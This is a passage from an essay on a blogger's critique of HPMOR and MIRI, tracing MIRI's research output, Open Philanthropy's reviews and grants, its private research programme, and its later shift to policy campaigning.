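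Hermione shows the difference between that aim and the result. She beats Harry in every class except broomstick riding and founds a society to fight bullies. When the bullies ambush it, Harry has already arranged for Professor Quirrell, who is Voldemort in disguise, to protect the girls. Harry and the headmaster then discuss whether they should have let her try. By the end she is almost indestructible, but su3su2u1 thought she had become little more than Harry's lab assistant. Yudkowsky told Gretta Duleba that the society was not in his original outline. He added it so that Hermione's later arrest would make sense and follow from her own choices. That gives her a reason to act, but her largest independent project still sets up something Voldemort does to her.

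Other readers with an interest in science liked the book much more. A reviewer of *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* on the website of USC Viterbi, an engineering school, was "left very impressed". Derek Sivers complains in his notes that the 660,000-word book needed an editor, but says reading it improved his thinking. This is some evidence against the claim that the book teaches badly, though not about whether its physics is right.

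### Where MIRI comes in

su3su2u1 turned to MIRI at the end of the review of chapter 2. They had been reading the comments on the novel and wanted to talk some of the commenters out of "a poor financial decision". A donation to MIRI would not save the world, they wrote, because the institute published so little. Most of the money would go on blog posts and fan fiction, and anyone who was happy with that should go ahead.

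su3su2u1 had reason to address the novel's readers. A site that carried the novel from February 2012 also had author's notes promoting CFAR and the Singularity Institute, MIRI's name at the time, according to Fanlore's *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*. But su3su2u1 gave no accounts or budget to support the claim about where the money went. Alexander's answer to the same jibe on Tumblr, that MIRI itself produced no fan fiction, also applies here.

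The other direct attack is in the review of chapter 109, where Quirrell tells Harry a story about Atlantis. A few Atlanteans foresaw the end of their world and tried to build a device that could grant wishes. The harder part was preventing the disasters it would cause. Some people praised the project, but almost nobody helped, and Atlantis perished before the device was ready. su3su2u1 read this as a flattering portrait of Friendly AI research, with Yudkowsky working in obscurity to save everyone. su3su2u1 countered that the work consisted of asking for donations to keep an unproductive institute going.

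The reading is persuasive because a machine that is much harder to make safe than to make powerful is very close to MIRI's picture of advanced AI. In 2025 Yudkowsky explained Atlantis only as part of the history of magic, in which magic repeatedly becomes too powerful and someone weakens it to save the world. This fits the reading but doesn't confirm it.

su3su2u1 also saw a connection between the novel's errors and Yudkowsky's other work. They wrote that when he dabbled in subjects he didn't know well, he gave experts a headache. This could matter to donors, because much of the case for MIRI rested on his judgement about the future of AI, which nobody could check like a proof. Errors in a character's speech about physics are still a poor way to measure that judgement.

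Mistakes closer to Yudkowsky's own field would matter more, and su3su2u1 claimed to have found two. In chapter 14, Harry says that no computer could simulate his time machine. su3su2u1 called this nonsense and asked how an "AI theorist" could get it wrong. They were probably right, since a computer with unlimited time could try every possible history of a finite world and keep one that was consistent. But in the same post they misjudged how much a time machine would speed up calculation, and had to add a correction. You could receive the answer to a hard problem from your future self, spend up to six hours checking it, and send it back.

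The second mistake is in chapter 33, where Harry treats an alliance with Draco as a prisoner's dilemma. In a real prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does. According to su3su2u1, if Draco cooperates in this contest, Harry can still come first by cooperating too, while betrayal guarantees him only second place. If that is right, Yudkowsky chose a bad example of a problem that MIRI's researchers studied.

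Even this is weak evidence about the quality of MIRI's mathematics. A proof's validity doesn't depend on what else its author has written, and Yudkowsky wrote both of MIRI's best-known drafts with other people. su3su2u1 did not judge those drafts by the novel, and was much kinder about the work on Löb's theorem than about HPMOR.

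## What did MIRI change, and what did later evaluators find?

In the two years after the exchange with Alexander, MIRI published much more mathematics and put more of it in venues specialists read. It then made most of its new research private, gave up on its main project in 2020, and turned to public campaigning. No source connects these changes with su3su2u1, and Muehlhauser had planned the change in publishing before the exchange.

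### The agenda and the papers of 2015 and 2016

MIRI published the agenda late in 2014 as "Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests". **Agent foundations** is the attempt to work out mathematically how an ideal reasoner would form beliefs and make decisions. Its problems included the Löbian obstacle and **logical uncertainty**, which is how to give sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that would take too long to prove or disprove. The summary in *MIRI posts its technical research agenda* adds a third problem, which is how an AI could reliably learn what to value when nobody can say exactly what "beneficial" behaviour is.

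According to Nate Soares, by then MIRI's executive director, the institute released ten papers on its technical agendas between January 2015 and March 2016. That is eight a year, about twice its rate in the years just before the exchange, although Soares didn't say how many had passed peer review. MIRI now put nearly all its effort into Friendly AI mathematics, which had been missing from its earlier journal articles. One paper appeared in the proceedings of a 2015 conference on computer-assisted proof. MIRI posted two more to arXiv in the spring of 2016, and posting papers there was the least su3su2u1 had asked for.

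The best-known result is "Logical Induction", which Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues posted on arXiv in September 2016. Suppose someone asks whether a certain digit of π, too far along for anyone to compute, is a 7. The answer is already fixed, but a reasoner with limited time should presumably put the chance at about 10%. The paper describes a program that gives every mathematical statement a probability and keeps revising these probabilities. It treats them as prices at which traders can bet, and proves that no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. The program must therefore eventually learn any pattern in mathematics that such a trader could keep making money from. The program is far too slow for practical use.

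### What did Open Philanthropy's reviewers think of the mathematics?

su3su2u1 had said little about whether MIRI's mathematics was any good. In 2016 Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker that has since renamed itself Coefficient Giving, asked specialists to read it. Karnofsky, who had criticised the institute in 2012, was now the grantmaker's executive director.

MIRI picked five papers or results from the previous eighteen months that it thought especially noteworthy. Open Philanthropy had asked MIRI to favour work by newer staff, so that the review would show what another hire might add. Open Philanthropy also wanted to avoid older work that might involve Paul Christiano, who was one of its technical advisers. Four of the five results concerned logical uncertainty. The fifth, by Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, was about how a theorem-proving program can reason about systems like itself.

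Two of four advisers (Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei) reviewed each of the first four papers. Open Philanthropy also recruited seven computer science professors and a graduate student as outside reviewers. MIRI had not yet written up the fifth result, logical induction, and wanted to keep it confidential. Only Christiano and Daniel Dewey, Open Philanthropy's programme officer for AI risk, reviewed it, after MIRI presented it in person. Dewey spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda as a whole.

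The reviewers generally found the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". Fallenstein and Kumar's paper was the clear exception, and its reviewer thought relatively few computer scientists could have written it. According to Open Philanthropy, its advisers thought the total was what an "intelligent but unsupervised graduate student" might produce in one to three years, and that a supervised student would have produced substantially more.

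This is very close to su3su2u1's comparison, but su3su2u1 counted papers, while the advisers judged the results, two of which MIRI hadn't published. However, the five results were only part of MIRI's output, and the selection favoured newer staff. Even Gregory, an EA Forum commenter who was otherwise very critical of MIRI, thought the student comparison unfair for this reason.

Most of the advisers also did not think solving the agenda's problems would be crucial to making advanced AI safe. They agreed strongly that the work was especially unlikely to help if transformative AI arrived within twenty years through deep learning, the training of large neural networks. Open Philanthropy called its low opinion of the agenda "particularly tentative", and some advisers thought versions of it could be valuable.

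Soares had predicted that the reviewers would be unimpressed. He gave one paper an 8% chance of seeming good to outsiders on its own, and another a 20% chance. He later explained on the EA Forum that the proof in the first paper had taken less than a week. The hard part, he said, was noticing that two natural approaches to logical uncertainty could not easily be combined, and noticing this had led to logical induction. Gregory replied that MIRI was beginning to sound "more like a mystical tradition than a research group" if 100 hours were not enough to convince someone like Dewey, who had worked with it before.

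The prediction shows that Soares was not just making excuses afterward. But MIRI had also said that reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made real progress. If that is right, their low opinion is only weak evidence against the work, but donors are no better able to judge it than they were in 2014.

### Why did it give the money anyway?

Open Philanthropy considered giving MIRI anything from nothing to $1.5 million a year, and chose $500,000. The maximum would have let MIRI hire four to six more researchers. Open Philanthropy made the grant partly because it doubted its own verdict. Few people were qualified to judge the work, and Christiano, the adviser who had thought about these questions longest, tended to be the most optimistic. It also thought that the grant might bring more people into a neglected field and that MIRI's research might improve. To a lesser extent,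 the grant was payment for the time MIRI's senior staff had spent on the review.

Alexander's defence of MIRI has further support. Open Philanthropy credited the institute with an important part in publicising and clarifying the problem of giving AI the right values, which MIRI had written about in depth as early as 2001. But Open Philanthropy also believed that MIRI's undiplomatic communication had often made mainstream AI researchers, whom su3su2u1 thought MIRI's outreach should reach, more dismissive of the problem or afraid of being associated with MIRI.

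Dewey published a separate assessment in 2017. He gave agent foundations about a 20% chance of significantly helping researchers build safe AI, assuming that the work matured and that little other safety research took place. He lowered this to about 10% to account for other research. He thought it more promising to train AI systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of. He also knew of no case in which a complete mathematical description of ideal reasoning had helped anyone fix or design a real AI system. Soares replied that basic theory of this sort had often proved useful, citing the work of Claude Shannon and Alan Turing.

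Like su3su2u1, Dewey counted it against MIRI that few AI researchers were interested in its work, but he gave a good reason not to rely on this too much. He was fairly sure that MIRI's work on decision theory, the study of rational choice, was a significant advance in philosophy, yet few professional philosophers had taken it up. He blamed poor communication and MIRI's distance from academia. He thought the same explanation was less likely for the AI work, because the reviewers had mostly understood the papers they disliked.

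Dewey concluded that MIRI was about the right size. Later that year, however, Open Philanthropy gave it $3.75 million over three years, raising its support from $500,000 to $1.25 million a year. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* explains that an outstanding machine learning researcher had reviewed logical induction very positively. Open Philanthropy had not previously found anyone of that standing who was so enthusiastic. It had also made other grants in the field by then, so a large one to MIRI would look less like a special endorsement. Most of its advisers' arguments still left it sceptical, but it now saw a better case that the research had a "nontrivial chance" of being extremely valuable.

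Gregory had bet Carl Shulman $1,000 at even odds that Open Philanthropy's next review of MIRI's research would not be more favourable. He lost because of the grant, and Shulman had him send the money to MIRI.

Open Philanthropy gave another $2.65 million in 2019 and $7.7 million in 2020, bringing its general support to about $14.6 million. These later grants are weak evidence about the mathematics. Open Philanthropy wrote in *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* that its view of the pros and cons had hardly changed, and that a committee had set the amount by combining its members' judgements.

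People who work on agent foundations still disagree about how much support it deserved. One has argued that Open Philanthropy deferred to AI researchers who did not yet take the danger seriously, when it should have given more weight to MIRI's early warnings. The same writer reported that a logic professor considered Christiano's 2013 result on truth and probability groundbreaking. A contributor to MIRI's work on cooperation through Löb's theorem replied that agent foundations was "only" an extremely enjoyable part of mathematics and philosophy, and had little to do with the AI that companies were now building.

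### Another argument about the number of papers

The 2017 grant revived the dispute about publications. Dunja, a philosopher of science, criticized the grant on the EA Forum in *How effective and efficient is the funding policy of Open...*, apparently in 2018. It was more than double the size of a starting grant from the European Research Council, which is about €1.5 million and one of Europe's most prestigious awards. Open Philanthropy had justified the grant mainly with one anonymous review. When Dunja asked about the review, Open Philanthropy replied that it did not have permission to share the reviewer's name or reasoning.

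Dunja first wrote that MIRI had published no journal article since 2015 and nothing at a prestigious AI conference. A correction added five conference papers from 2016, some of which looked like technical reports. Dunja found none for 2017.

Gregory, who had once drafted a study of MIRI's publications, now defended its record. He pointed to two papers at Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence, a leading conference, although one had no author affiliated with MIRI. Parts of "Logical Induction" had also appeared in 2017 at TARK, a respectable conference on reasoning about knowledge. He had compared MIRI with Norwegian computer scientists, who each published roughly half a paper to one paper a year, and found that its output per person was about the same. By this rough measure, MIRI's output had become ordinary for its size, which it had not been in its first decade.

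Dunja answered that a few papers in two or three years was still poor for a funded group, but objected more to the choice of a single reviewer. A panel would have been less likely to share one person's bias or blind spot. Defenders said that MIRI existed partly to free researchers from the pressure to publish, and that a funder could ask a trusted expert whether the work looked sensible. Dunja was willing to drop the paper count if someone proposed a replacement, but nobody offered a test that an outsider could apply.

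Other outside assessments relied less on counting. *2018 AI Safety Literature Review and Charity* (2018), a survey of the field for donors, described MIRI as the largest group devoted purely to existential risk from AI and said it was working on mathematics that academics were unlikely to produce.

None of these evaluators named su3su2u1. Open Philanthropy listed its sources for the 2016 review, and the Tumblr posts are not among them. Known references to su3su2u1 come from forums and blogs. Open Philanthropy and Dunja reached some conclusions similar to su3su2u1's. If they did so independently, their agreement supports the critique better than a citation would. Karnofsky, at least, doubted MIRI's output without needing su3su2u1's critique, as his complaints from 2012 show.

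### The research that MIRI kept to itself

In 2017 MIRI began a new line of research. *MIRI 2017 Fundraiser and Strategy Update* (2017) explains that MIRI had hoped since 2015 to run several programmes at once when it could pay for a larger team. In November 2018 it announced that it would keep new results private by default. A MIRI employee later said it did this for fear of speeding up progress towards superintelligence. Anna Salamon, a board member, recalled that MIRI had earlier taken great care to check that logical induction "wasn't dangerous" before releasing it, although the work involved no practical engineering.

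The new work involved writing software as well as proofs. Developers train neural networks by gradient descent, which makes many small adjustments to reduce the network's errors, and the resulting networks are hard to understand. Soares (2018), in *2018 Update*, wrote that MIRI was looking for a different foundation that would be transparent from the start. He called the aim "deconfusion", meaning the ability to think about a subject without accidentally talking nonsense. He admitted that the evidence of progress so far was mostly abstract argument, with few demonstrations.

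Soares also reported that he had solved the original version of the tiling agents problem, the subject of the draft that had waited so long for a reviewer. He said a paper would be out "soon. Or, at least, eventually", because he no longer spent much time writing papers. MIRI was now asking donors to support results that outsiders could not read or check.

In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. He did not know whether the theory was wrong, the problem was too hard, or MIRI had carried out the work badly. Progress had been too slow, given how soon he thought advanced AI might arrive. MIRI expected to spend slightly more than $7.4 million that year, compared with $1.65 million in 2015.

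MIRI still published some work. The 2020 update lists a journal paper on approximation algorithms by Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel, and several new mathematical frameworks that MIRI researchers had posted online. MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) also belatedly announces Andrew Critch's generalisation of Löb's theorem to reasoners with limited resources, which the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* published in 2019. *The Journal of Philosophy* accepted a paper on decision theory by Soares and Ben Levinstein. These papers are good evidence against Yudkowsky's view that there was little point in sending such work to journals. By MIRI's own account, though, its public work was not representative of its research as a whole.

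### From mathematics to campaigning

At the start of 2024, MIRI's new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, announced that policy and communications would probably take priority over research. MIRI thought it very unlikely that anyone would learn to make superhuman AI safe in time. It now wanted governments to agree to halt progress towards such systems, and the release of ChatGPT had made politicians and the public much more willing to listen. One colleague argued in a footnote that MIRI was still better suited to research.

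A reader asked why MIRI put its views on LessWrong when it could reach a wider audience through journals. Another commenter answered that academic publishing was far too slow. The objection to this, much the same as in 2014, was that MIRI had held these views for decades and so had had plenty of time.

In 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a bestseller arguing that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. MIRI's governance researchers drafted an international agreement to prevent this, and Bourgon testified before a Canadian House of Commons committee. MIRI planned to expand both kinds of work in 2026 and to do a small amount of technical research.

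To pay for this, MIRI held its first fundraiser in six years at the end of 2025, with a target of $6 million. On the EA Forum, a reader asked for "a concrete list of MIRI's outputs and budget for the last several years". The reader suggested that for any projects too dangerous to describe, MIRI could at least say how many hours they had taken and whether they were still going.

A MIRI employee, not speaking for the whole institute, replied that secrecy was not the main obstacle. MIRI published some lists and budget figures in some years, but it wanted the freedom to try unusual projects without justifying each one exhaustively. The employee expected most to fail and thought a few might succeed spectacularly, and said that donors who wanted to buy a known product "should rightly send fewer of their dollars to MIRI". The reader pointed out that other charities with changeable plans still had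 to explain to donors what they had achieved, and asked which of MIRI's projects had succeeded and how MIRI could tell.

The employee called agent foundations and the book clear successes, and said that many of the team's ideas had become basic to discussions of agency among AI researchers. In the employee's view, the later research push had been the right bet but had produced "(essentially) nothing". The employee gave no costs for individual projects, and said that past work was little help in judging future work because MIRI meant to try things it had never tried.
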